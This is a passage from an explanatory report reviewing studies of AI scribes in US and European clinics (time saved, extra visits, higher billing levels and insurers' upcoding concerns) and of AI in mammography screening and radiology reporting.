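None of the randomized trials of AI scribes counted how many patients the clinicians saw. Researchers can look for a change in output in the records of health systems that have bought the software, which cover visits and bills for thousands of clinicians. But clinicians usually chose whether to sign up, and those who did may be busier than their colleagues or slower at typing. A simple comparison between the two groups would wrongly attribute the effects of those differences to the software.

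### How researchers measure a rollout

Researchers usually correct for this with *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change among clinicians who got a scribe and subtracts the change over the same period among those who did not. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems. Weekly visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8 among the 1,809 clinicians who got access to an AI scribe, and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others. The fall was therefore about 0.4 visits a week smaller among those with access, or 0.49 smaller in the full model, which adjusts for fixed differences between clinicians and between months.

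The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the software. They moved mostly in parallel before adoption, which supports that assumption, but those earlier trends can't show whether some doctors signed up because they were about to take on more patients.

Visits are a crude measure of medical work, since one may take ten minutes and another an hour. American hospitals and insurers also count *relative value units* (RVUs), which give complex services more weight. For example, a simple office visit of about 15 minutes earns 1.30 units of physician work, and a complex one of about 45 minutes earns 2.80 (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, 2026). A doctor's RVUs can rise because she sees more patients, treats harder cases, or bills the same care at a higher level.

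### Small savings at five academic centers

Rotenstein and colleagues measured time in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled appointments:

| Outcome | Change with an AI scribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes | −16.0 minutes (10%) | −18.3 to −13.7 |
| All use of the record | −13.4 minutes (3%) | −17.7 to −9.1 |
| Record use outside scheduled hours | −3.1 minutes | −6.8 to +0.5 |
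| Visits per week | +0.49 (1.7%) | +0.17 to +0.81 |

If note-writing fell by 16.0 minutes and all record use by only 13.4, clinicians spent about 2.6 minutes more on other work in the record. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that the clinicians were answering patients' messages, dealing with test results or reading old notes. This extra work would take up about a sixth of the time saved on notes, and it would count as neglected work if someone had been putting it off.

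The gap is not firmly established, however. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, its 95% interval would run from about −2.3 to +7.5 minutes. The true interval is probably narrower, because note-writing is part of all record use and the errors are therefore related, but it would still include zero unless they were very strongly positively correlated. The gap is reversed in the unadjusted averages, where total record use fell by about 26 minutes more among clinicians with a scribe than among those without, and note-writing fell by only 13 minutes more. That comparison is cruder, since it counts everyone at a health system as "after" from the month its first clinician got the software.

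The pattern also differs by type of staff. Among attending physicians, who are fully trained, note-writing time fell by 13.3 minutes but total time in the record fell by only 8.2, so time on other record work rose by about five minutes. Among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, total record time fell by 39.3 minutes and note-writing time by 27.6, so time on other record work fell too. *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes* (2025), an earlier study of 45 physicians with no control group, also found a larger drop in total record time (20 minutes a day) than in note-writing time (about 7). Some attending physicians probably did move time from notes to their inboxes, but clinicians in general may not have.

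Clinicians who saved more time often added more visits. Residents (doctors still in training) saved the most time on notes, 94 minutes, and added the most visits, 2.6 a week, though only 37 of them had a scribe. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants added nearly two visits, while attending physicians, who saved about half as much time, added 0.24, which could be chance. The pattern did not hold across specialties. Primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes and added only 0.18 visits, which could also be chance, while medical specialists saved less than half as much time and added 0.67. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes and added one visit a week, but only about a third of those with access used it that often.

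None of the five health systems made clinicians book more patients in return for the software, so the result reflects what clinicians did when the choice was largely theirs. A stricter employer might have got more visits from the same time savings. The sample is also unusual because many academic doctors see patients only part of the week. A family doctor with 80 or 90 visits a week has far more notes to save time on.

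### Evenings and output at other health systems

In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) followed 1,565 attending physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), of whom 698 took up an AI scribe. Those who did had 0.80 more visits a week (0.05 to 1.56) and 1.81 more RVUs (0.86 to 2.75), gains that UCSF puts at 2.8% and 5.8%. UCSF was also one of the sites in the five-center study, which Holmgren worked on.

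The percentages imply a starting point of about 29 visits and 31 RVUs a week, or roughly 1.1 RVUs per visit. At that rate, 0.80 extra visits would add about 0.9 RVUs, half of the gain. The other half must have come from more RVUs per visit, which Holmgren and colleagues find rose by 0.04. They leave open whether that reflects more care or a change in coding. The whole gain is worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare rates. UCSF supplied nearly a third of the scribe users in the five-center study, so the two results don't independently confirm each other.

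Researchers at Beth Israel Lahey Health, another US system, found no gain in output. According to Europa Press' *La IA ahorra tiempo a los médicos al redactar informes* (2026), their study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* covered 902 clinicians and more than 1.6 million visits between July 2024 and January 2026. Signing up for a scribe cut the time clinicians had a note open by 1.2 minutes per visit, and by 2.5 minutes among frequent users. Clinicians did not finish more notes on the same day, do less documentation after hours or become more productive. A study can easily miss an increase in visits of less than 2%, so this result need not contradict the five-center study. It does make a large increase less believable, especially since the study ran for a year and a half, long enough for managers to have changed some schedules.

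Headline totals can make small time savings look large. AMA's *AI scribes save 15,000 hours—and restore the human side of medicine* (2025) reports that The Permanente Medical Group's doctors saved an estimated 15,791 hours in a year. They had more than 2.5 million patient encounters in that time, so they saved about 23 seconds per encounter.

The evidence on evening work is mixed. Bruce (2026) reports in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* that after-hours record work there fell by up to 16.6%. Harvey (2026) also found a decrease in a pilot, but no significant change in burnout. In the five-center study, the fall in after-hours work became statistically significant when Rotenstein and colleagues left out either of two sites or used a different estimator. Nearly all of these results are consistent with clinicians doing a few minutes less work in the evening, but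 not with their having the evening free.

The largest fall in after-hours work came from a program that kept a human scribe. At 14 primary care practices of Massachusetts General Hospital, AI drafted the note and a remote scribe entered the final version for the clinician to review. Mass General Brigham's *Hybrid Ambient Documentation Decreases After-Hours Work, Note Delays for Physicians* reports that by day 50, after-hours work had fallen by more than 40% and RVUs had risen by 12%. According to I.M. Matters (2025), an American College of Physicians publication, after-hours work rose at first and was 32% above its old level on day 10, so a two-week trial would have shown an increase.

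The human scribe is a likely reason for the better result, because the scribe did part of the work of turning a draft into a finished note. The scribe also has to be paid a salary. Who joined matters too, because only 66 of the 181 eligible clinicians did, and they had an average of 691 patients on their lists, compared with 544 for the rest. They therefore had more paperwork to cut and perhaps more patients asking to be seen.

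### A much larger estimate

Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin studied a network of six hospitals that gave its physicians access to the scribe Abridge at different times. In their July 2026 draft, written for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, they report that access raised each physician's monthly relative value units (RVUs) by about 20%. Appointments rose by five or six a month, and visits in the two most complex billing categories rose by about three.

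In weekly terms, the visits are not far from the other estimates, but the RVUs are:

| | Rotenstein and colleagues | Holmgren and colleagues | Aslim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra visits a week | 0.49 | 0.80 | about 1.3 |
| Extra RVUs a week | Not reported | 1.81 | about 8 |
| Level before the scribe | 28 visits a week | about 31 RVUs a week | about 52 RVUs a week |
| Who counts as having a scribe | Clinicians with access, mostly volunteers | Physicians who took up the offer | Every physician, once eligible |
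| Incentive to see more patients | No requirement | No requirement | Contracts typically include an RVU bonus |
| Product | Ambience, DAX or Abridge | One of two products | Abridge |

The physicians in Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin's study started from more RVUs than those at UCSF, so a low baseline does not explain their large percentage gain. Their higher baseline probably reflects a wider range of work. The UCSF figures cover outpatient visits, whereas the network's roster includes all of its physicians, some of whom presumably operate or treat hospital inpatients. A few more operations could raise RVUs a good deal without adding many appointments, but it is hard to see why a scribe would lead to more operations.

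The rules for eligibility do not explain the gap either. Aslim and colleagues count every physician from the month of eligibility, including those who never turned the scribe on, which should make their estimate smaller than one based on volunteers. Their design has an advantage because physicians did not choose when to get access and did not know the date in advance. However, Aslim and colleagues do not explain in the draft how the network chose the order of access. If clinics that were already expanding came first, the estimate would wrongly attribute their growth to the scribe.

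Pay could explain some of the difference. A doctor whose bonus depends on RVUs has a reason to fill saved time with appointments, especially short ones, because three simple visits earn 3.90 RVUs in the time one complex visit earns 2.80. But the other health systems may pay similar bonuses, since a study with no productivity requirement can still include doctors who earn more by doing more. Aslim and colleagues do not compare doctors with and without a bonus.

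The choice of product is an unlikely explanation, because some of the clinicians in the five-center study also used Abridge. The statistical method is also an unlikely explanation. When clinicians get a tool at different times, ordinary difference-in-differences can use early adopters as a comparison group for later ones, which distorts the result if the effect grows over time. Aslim and colleagues used a newer estimator that avoids this. Rotenstein and colleagues also ran that estimator as a check and got results similar to their main ones.

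The draft's own figures raise more serious doubts. It gives the gain as 35 RVUs a month, "about 21 percent" of a starting average of 226.8. But 35 is 15% of 226.8, and 21% would be about 48. The extra visits don't account for 35 RVUs either. Even if all six were complex visits at 2.80 RVUs each, and three existing visits also moved up from 1.30 to 2.80, the total would be about 21. The other 14 or so would have to come from something else.

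The data from Abridge give further reason to doubt that the scribe caused the gain. After becoming eligible, physicians produced an average of 29 AI notes a month, between one and two per working day, and kept the AI's note in only 29% of sessions. For the scribe to have caused the whole gain, each AI note would have had to bring in an extra 1.2 RVUs, nearly as much as another simple visit. The extra appointments would also take time. If three of them took 45 minutes each and two or three took 15 minutes each, they would fill almost three hours a month. That is about six minutes per AI note, while frequent users at Beth Israel Lahey saved 2.5 minutes per note.

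Aslim and colleagues report that the gain appeared within the first few months, when physicians were using the scribe much less than they did later. Use grew to nearly 80 notes a month after a year, which might make a large effect possible eventually but doesn't explain the early gain. They present the productivity results in graphs, with no table of estimates, and note in a footnote that the full analysis of the health records was still to come.

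For now, the smaller estimates deserve much more weight. They come with confidence intervals, they cover several health systems and products, and the time scribes save is enough to account for them. In academic clinics that do not require more bookings, scribes plausibly raise visits by 0% to 3% and RVUs by somewhat more. Aslim and colleagues' estimate of visits could still be about right for a network with different incentives. Splitting their RVU result by specialty would be a good test of whether the scribe caused the gain. Primary care physicians in the network produced 56 AI notes a month and other physicians only 18, so if it did, most of the gain should be in primary care.

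### Where the saved time went

The five-center results allow a rough accounting for one clinician. Suppose she has 20 hours of appointments a week and a visit takes half an hour. Scaling up the estimates for eight scheduled hours, she saves 40 minutes a week on notes:

| Use of the time | Minutes a week |
|---|---|
| Other work in the record | 6.5 |
| Less record work outside scheduled hours | 7.8 |
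| Half an extra visit | 14.7 |
| Not accounted for | 11.0 |
| Total | 40.0 |

Every entry is uncertain. The confidence interval for visits is enough by itself to put the last row anywhere from 1 to 21 minutes. Still, the table shows why the estimates of extra visits are small. Even if the doctor spent all 40 minutes on extra visits, she could add only 1.3 a week, which is about what Aslim and colleagues report. Their estimate would be right only if doctors like her used all the saved time for more appointments, rather than for themselves or the patients already in the room.

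There is no row for staff hours cut because these studies follow clinicians who stayed in their jobs.

Observers can see how clinicians spend the consultation minutes that record systems don't account for. In Singapore, clinicians using a scribe looked at the patient for 77% of the consultation, up from 70%, while the average consultation lasted about as long as before. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 8.4 minutes of eye contact instead of 8.0, an increase equal to half of the 0.8 minutes they saved on documentation. Tan and Heng's team surveyed 39 patients, and 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. The clinicians were experienced users who chose which sessions were observed. They also had to finish each note on the spot, so the study could not have found any time saved in the evening.

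In *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026), observers timed 535 consultations by 12 Dutch family doctors before and after they got an AI scribe. Documentation took 43 seconds less per consultation with the scribe. The whole consultation was 61 seconds shorter on average, but the interval ran from 132 seconds shorter to 1 second longer, so it is unclear whether consultations got shorter.

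Most of the Dutch doctors said they ran less late. One reported using the time saved to deal with more complaints in the same consultation, and others spent it on running the practice. Dealing with more complaints was not a general pattern, since patients brought an average of 1.26 before the scribe and 1.25 with it. Some of the time saved was of no use, because a few doctors had previously typed while the patient undressed for an examination, and with the scribe they just waited.

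A manager who wants to use the saved time for more appointments would also have trouble finding out which physicians have saved any. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), 86.5% of the UCSF physicians who answered a survey said that the scribe reduced their documentation time. Their estimates of the time saved had no clear relation to the savings measured in the record system. Most of the measured savings went to physicians who had been slow at writing notes. If the manager gave an extra patient to every physician who reported saving time, many would have no extra time to see that patient and might lose the relief that made them like the scribe.

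## Longer notes and higher bills

At UCSF, about half of the extra RVUs from doctors with an AI scribe came from more RVUs per visit rather than more visits. The doctors may have used the saved time to do more for each patient, which would raise the service standard. Or they may have given the same care and billed more for it. A scribe puts more of each conversation into the note, and the note helps determine what a US insurer pays.

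### Notes usually get longer

*AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarizes a study in which clinicians who used a scribe spent modestly less time on documentation but produced longer notes. *For the record*, a review of scribe software in dentistry and other health care, cites several more studies with the same two results. In some of them, clinicians also typed a smaller share of the text.

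Van Linschoten and colleagues found that Dutch family doctors' notes also got longer. US billing rules don't apply in the Netherlands, so seeking higher bills can't be the only reason. Once software writes the draft, an extra paragraph takes the doctor almost no effort, as with the templates in earlier electronic records. The longer notes contained more examination findings and plans but fewer symptoms, and the drafts often missed what patients conveyed without words. Doctors had to review every draft, and longer drafts take longer to check.

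Emergency departments may be an exception. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, notes written with a scribe were 690 characters shorter than those written without one, after adjustment for differences between patients. That is about 6% of the average length of a note written without a scribe. Emergency notes may have had more text to cut, because doctors often fill them with text copied from earlier notes. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload, Efficiency* found less copied text in AI-assisted emergency notes, but the researchers did not check whether those notes were accurate.

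### How a fuller note can raise the bill

US doctors bill an office visit at one of several levels, with level 5 the highest. Since 2021 the level has depended either on the total time the doctor spends on the patient that day or on how complex the medical decisions are. Complexity has three parts: the problems the doctor deals with, the information she reviews, and the risk of the treatment. To bill a given level based on complexity, the visit has to reach that level on at least two of the three.

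Suppose a patient comes in about her high blood pressure, and both it and her diabetes are under control. The doctor renews her blood pressure prescription, asks about her diabetes, and decides to leave that treatment as it is. Writing the note from memory in the evening, the doctor mentions only the blood pressure. The visit is level 3 because one stable chronic condition counts as a low-complexity problem, even though prescribing a drug counts as moderate risk. A scribe's draft would also include the diabetes. Two stable chronic conditions count as moderate complexity, so the same visit would be level 4.

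| | Note from memory | Note drafted by a scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the note | Blood pressure | Blood pressure and diabetes |
| Billing level | 3 | 4 |
| RVUs for the physician's work | 1.30 | 1.92 |
| Medicare payment for that work in 2026, at $33.40 per RVU | $43.42 | $64.13 |

The fuller note brings in $20.71 more for identical care. The difference in the full fee is larger because Medicare also pays toward the clinic's costs. If about one visit in 15 moved from level 3 to level 4 like this, the average would rise by 0.04 RVUs per visit, which matches the increase at UCSF.

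The higher bill in this example is legitimate because the doctor considered the diabetes. If the patient had mentioned it and the doctor had moved on, billing level 4 would be *upcoding*, or charging for more complex care than the doctor provided. A draft note can look much the same in both cases. When doctors bill by time, finishing the note sooner can instead lower the bill, because time spent writing it that day counts toward the total.

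Providers argue that notes used to leave out a lot of work. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* reports the view that doctors who write their notes long after an appointment forget some of what they discussed, and so don't bill for it. Eastwood, a writer on health technology, gives the example of a visit that starts with a painful toe and goes on to diabetes risk, stress at home and whether the patient can still drive. Few of those topics would appear in a note typed after hours.

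Scribe vendors also sell their products as a way to bill more. The health policy researchers Paige Nong and Hannah Neprash examined this in a 2026 article for *JAMA Health Forum*. In NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, Neprash said that billing tools are now ubiquitous in scribes, and that some vendors advertise the ability to maximize the number and severity of recorded diagnoses. Insurers pay some clinics more for sicker patients. If a scribe's note causes a preventive visit to be billed as a visit for a medical problem, the patient may learn of the change only from a higher bill.

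Neprash puts the cost of a scribe at $300 to $500 per user per month. UCSF's gain of $3,044 a year per physician would not cover even a $300 subscription. At $400 a month, a clinic could recover the cost by moving about 230 visits a year, or about five a week, from level 3 to level 4, counting only the payment for the physician's work. This takes none of the doctor's time and is easier than finding room for more visits. Higher billing could therefore help doctors keep the time they save, since a manager who has already recovered the cost of the scribe has less reason to add patients to the schedule.

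### Billing levels at six health systems

*Coding intensity* is how severe or complex the billed diagnoses and services are for a given set of patients. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* measured it at six large health systems that had announced they were adopting AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of returning patients' visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. The share rose more for new patients' visits, going from 60.5% to 80.0% at one system.

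These figures are weak evidence of how much of the rise the scribes caused. The comparison includes no health systems without scribes, and it starts years before most adopters had scribes. The billing rules also changed partway through. In an earlier Trilliant Health analysis of physician offices nationwide, level 4 visits rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. That 6.5-point increase is not much smaller than the rise at some of the six systems, even though it leaves out level 5 visits and the last year.

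The changes from 2021 to 2024 are more informative because they start after the new rules took effect. For returning patients with mental and behavioral disorders, the share of visits at the top two levels rose from 63.1% to 72.6%, but for ear diseases it rose only from 33.1% to 35.0%. One would expect this difference if scribes were the cause, since a mental health visit is mostly conversation, but a real worsening of patients' mental health could also explain it.

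Trilliant Health argues that fraud is unlikely because it would take a conspiracy among software companies or among doctors at unrelated health systems. But upcoding doesn't require one. Each health system earns more from higher levels, and Trilliant Health itself thinks at least some vendors of coding software have promoted their products as a way to maximize payment. Many doctors could each accept a slightly generous draft without intending to cheat.

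### The insurers' $2.3 billion estimate

BCBSA, the association of Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, put the added spending linked to AI-enabled hospital coding at about $2.3 billion. According to HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), the total covers three years and includes $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The estimate comes from Blue Health Intelligence, the insurers' data partner, which Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026) notes is also a licensee of Blue Cross Blue Shield. The estimate covers more than scribes, because hospitals also use coding software that searches the whole record, including laboratory results, for further diagnoses to bill.

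Insurers usually pay a hospital a set amount for each type of admission, and more if the patient has complications. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, examined Blue Cross claims from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where it rose fastest, and by 4.2 points in the others. Wennberg and colleagues take the difference as a sign that something changed at the first group of hospitals, but some difference was inevitable because they chose that group for its fast growth.

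The most striking increase was in anemia after heavy blood loss in childbirth:

| Hospitals | Anemia diagnoses, 2022 | Anemia diagnoses, 2025 | Transfusions, 2022 | Transfusions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia diagnoses grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Diagnoses tripled at the first group of hospitals, while transfusions rose by less than half a percentage point. Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for health care finance staff, replied that doctors often treat this anemia with iron or just monitor it, so the lack of a transfusion does not make the diagnosis wrong. The table partly supports Stack's view that hospitals had been missing cases. The first group started at about half the others' diagnosis rate, so the first half of its increase could have been catching up. Catching up can't explain why it ended up 4 percentage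 points above the others, unless the others are still missing many cases.

An audit gives stronger evidence of upcoding. One insurer reviewed maternity cases at a hospital system where the share with this anemia diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years, and found that fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. But the insurer had picked one of the most extreme systems in the country, so the result can't be generalized to other hospitals. The anemia diagnoses account for only $22 million of the added spending, about 3% of the inpatient total.

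The link to AI is weaker still. Wennberg and colleagues did not observe which hospitals used AI, so they inferred the link from the rise in coding as the tools spread. They calculated the inpatient cost by comparing what insurers paid with what they would have paid if the share of complex cases had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. This method attributes the whole increase to coding, including any part due to sicker patients. They also cite government findings that hospitals were already billing Medicare for more severe cases between 2014 and 2019, before generative AI could have contributed. The $2.3 billion is therefore better read as an estimate of what rising coding intensity cost these insurers than of what AI added.

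The hospitals' main counterargument is that the population is older and sicker. As evidence, AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), from the American Hospital Association, cites a rise of about 5% from 2019 to 2024 in the case-mix index, which summarizes how ill a hospital's patients are. But hospitals calculate that index from the same coded diagnoses that are in dispute, so it would also rise if they recorded more about patients who were no sicker than before.

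### More care or a fuller record

Aslim and colleagues side with the providers. They argue that the extra visits billed at level 4 or 5 in their study reflect care that doctors delivered, because a scribe records each visit more completely. But a more complete note could also include problems the doctor never dealt with. They report no comparison with treatments, outcomes or recordings that would rule this out.

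They also suggest that doctors may previously have billed some visits at too low a level. If so, a doctor's RVUs can rise without her becoming more productive, because she now gets credit for all the care she was already providing. Such a rise doesn't show that she used saved time to provide additional care.

Three kinds of data could show which explanation is right:

| Explanation | Treatment of similar patients | Their health | Billed level compared with a recording |
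|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors do more in each visit | More tests, prescriptions or advice | May improve | Accurate, and the recordings contain more care |
| Notes used to leave out work | No change | No change | Too low without a scribe, accurate with one |
| Notes now overstate the work | No change | No change | Too high with a scribe |

Researchers can look for additional treatment using only claims and medical records. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* compares four groups of about 5,000 primary care notes each: notes written with an AI scribe, with a human scribe, with neither before the AI arrived, and with neither after it arrived. Average depression scores were nearly identical across the groups. Researchers could use similarly matched groups to compare billing levels and treatments fairly.

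Only recordings of visits can show whether earlier notes left out too much or the new ones include too much. A good trial would record every visit but give the doctor the AI's draft in only half of them, chosen at random. Independent coders would then assign each visit a billing level from the recording and the test results, without knowing whether the doctor had seen a draft. The average gap between their level and the billed one would show how accurate the bills were with and without the AI's draft.

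Trilliant Health argues that insurers could already audit claims this way because scribes record the visits, but the recordings may no longer exist. The hospital network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps them for 30 days. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), published in July by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, warns that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts. It concludes that the accuracy of AI scribes and coding tools may be hard to verify and that their overall effect on health spending is uncertain. Scribes probably raise bills, since they record more billable detail and vendors sell them partly for that purpose, but no study has isolated the size of the effect.

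The lack of complaints from insurers does not show that the higher billing was justified either. Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* reports that the UCSF study found no evidence of a rise in billing denials. An editorial published with the study took this as a sign that scribes had not compromised billing integrity. But insurers may not have been checking whether each billed level was justified, and a reviewer who reads only the note cannot catch a mistake in it.

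### How insurers respond

Some insurers now cut payments automatically. AHA, the hospitals' lobby, describes programs that pay a high-level visit at a lower rate without anyone reviewing the medical documentation, leaving the provider to appeal. It says insurers often reverse the cut on appeal but gives no figures, and it has an interest in making the programs look arbitrary. It has a point that insurers are inconsistent, since they also earn more from Medicare when they report sicker members. AHA cites a 2025 estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans.

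HFMA reports that Neprash calls the contest the "AI coding wars" because each side keeps trying to outdo the other. Suppose the invented clinic, whose scribe saved 25 hours a week, has 1,000 visits a week, and an insurer's software lowers the billing level of 5% of them. Appealing all 50 decisions at 15 minutes each would take 12.5 hours a week, half of what the scribe saved. Billing staff would do most of this work, so the doctors might still feel relief even though the clinic as a whole saved much less time.

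The clinic could also accept some of the cuts. If an appeal costs $10 in staff time and the disputed amount is $20, appealing pays only when the clinic expects to win more than half the time. The insurer saves money on every cut that is not worth contesting, even when the original bill was right. Doctors who always bill accurately would lose income, while those who upcode would lose only some of their gain.

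AI could either reduce or increase the work in billing jobs. GAO notes that new AI tools could make human coders faster or replace them entirely, and cites a developer's report that its software cut coding costs in one five-hospital system's emergency departments by more than $1 million a year. Disputes with insurers would create some work for billing staff, but only as long as people, rather than software, wrote the appeals. The hours spent on those disputes would not go toward treating more patients.

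## Radiology: reading trials and the demand for radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He compared radiologists to a coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

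The ten years in Hinton's 2016 forecast have passed, and American hospitals are struggling to hire radiologists. Hinton said in 2025 that the forecast had only been about analyzing images. That part has held up fairly well, since AI now does better than radiologists on many tests of reading images. His advice to stop training radiologists was bad. Training often takes five or six years, so a doctor who ignored him and started in 2016 would have finished around 2022, in time for a shortage.

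An AI scribe takes over a doctor's paperwork, but in radiology AI can do much of the main task, reading scans. If the time AI saves displaces doctors anywhere in medicine, it should be in radiology.

### Fewer readings per mammogram

Many breast screening programs have two radiologists read every mammogram, although most show no sign of cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the women who need only one radiologist to read their mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

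*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that AI cut the reading workload by 44%, from two readings per woman to about 1.1. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it.

Finding more cancers helps only if they would have done harm, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI was at most 20% worse. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to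 18% more, so AI narrowly met that standard. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) without raising more false alarms.

AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have appeared later, when they were harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The panel takes the hopeful view that these cancers were worth finding early, because most were small, invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes. Either way, finding them brings forward or creates diagnostic and treatment work, some of it for radiologists.

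*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany's screening program, where AI was in ordinary use. In this study, called PRAIM, the software tagged examinations as normal if they looked very safe and showed an alert if a radiologist dismissed one that looked very suspicious. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use it. After adjustment, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and they called back slightly fewer women when using AI. The study was not randomized, and some of its authors work for the company that makes the software, but its results agree with the Swedish trial's.

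German rules require two radiologists to read each screening mammogram, so AI did not eliminate any readings. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations the software tagged normal and 67 seconds on the rest. Easy mammograms were presumably quick to read before software tagged them, so the 43% difference does not measure time saved. Eisemann and colleagues could not time readings done without AI.

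The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, which were 57% of the total, screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have had to come back. Automation would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists using the AI found among those examinations. The AI's alerts led to 204 diagnoses.

### What happened to the saved readings

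The MASAI trial's reported outcomes concern cancers and readings, so they don't show that the saved readings led to fewer staff, shorter waits or more screening. In AJMC, a journal of managed care, Gommers expressed hope that radiologists could turn to other tasks, "which might shorten the waiting times for patients".

The effect on staffing would be small because reading a mammogram is quick. In the trial, AI-supported screening of about 53,000 women saved roughly 47,000 readings. At the German average of 39 seconds for an examination tagged normal, those readings would take about 500 hours over 20 months, or roughly a fifth of one full-time job. This estimate combines figures from two countries, but even at 67 seconds a reading, the saving would be less than a third of a job.

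Faster reading does not bring in more women either, because a screening program invites them at fixed ages and intervals. A rebound would happen only if the people who set those rules expanded the program. During the study, Germany's program invited women aged 50 to 69, and recent guidelines recommend starting at 40 or 45 and continuing to 74. A program that extended its ages from 50–69 to 40–74 would invite about 75% more women, assuming equal numbers at every age. With 44% fewer readings per woman, the total number of readings would then be only 2% lower than before. This would count as a rebound only if the program would not have expanded without AI.

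### AI-drafted reports

Outside screening, a radiologist has to describe everything important in a scan and dictate a report. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied software at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital US system, that drafts a report within seconds of an X-ray. With the software, the average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5%, over 11,980 X-rays. Other radiologists, who did not know which reports had started as AI drafts, rated both kinds as equally accurate. The study compared the radiologists' work with their own earlier work, and colleagues without the software did not speed up over the same period.

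Huang and colleagues say the saving would reduce the shifts needed from about 79 to 67. That difference of 12 eight-hour shifts is 96 hours, but Huang and colleagues also give the net saving as just over 63 hours, or about 19 seconds per X-ray. The larger figure comes from a statistical model's averages, which may not reflect the actual mix of X-rays and radiologists. With either figure, the reduction in shifts is only a calculation, since they do not report that Northwestern scheduled fewer shifts.

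Newer studies report much larger time savings, but their evidence is weaker. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), eight radiologists in Singapore took a median of 2 minutes per chest X-ray without AI and 32 seconds with it. For normal X-rays, the median with AI was 12 seconds. But the radiologists read the same 1,054 X-rays both times, first without AI and then with it at least four weeks later, and different computer systems timed the two sessions. The study also did not test accuracy, which is a concern when a doctor approves a report in 12 seconds. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), which tests a model that drafts reports on CT scans (detailed three-dimensional X-rays), reporting time fell from 26 to 13 minutes by the radiologists' own estimates.

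A longer study in Beijing shows that results can depend on the hospital. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, by Liu, Wu and colleagues, examined 185,044 CT reports from two hospitals that had installed software to find lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. It compared chest scans with other scans before and after the software was installed. Junior radiologists' drafting time fell by 1.4 minutes at one hospital, with a larger saving in the second year. At the other hospital, it rose by 0.9 minutes, which could be chance. The combined estimate is an increase of 0.86 minutes, but it is hard to interpret because the hospital that saved time supplied 21% of the chest reports before AI and 75% afterward.

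AI can therefore speed up reading and reporting, probably by more now than in 2024.

### Radiologists since 2016

The US figures show a profession that has grown slowly and become much better paid:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Practicing radiologists | about 34,000 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) |
| Share leaving the profession each year | 1.1% (2014) | 2.5% (2022) |
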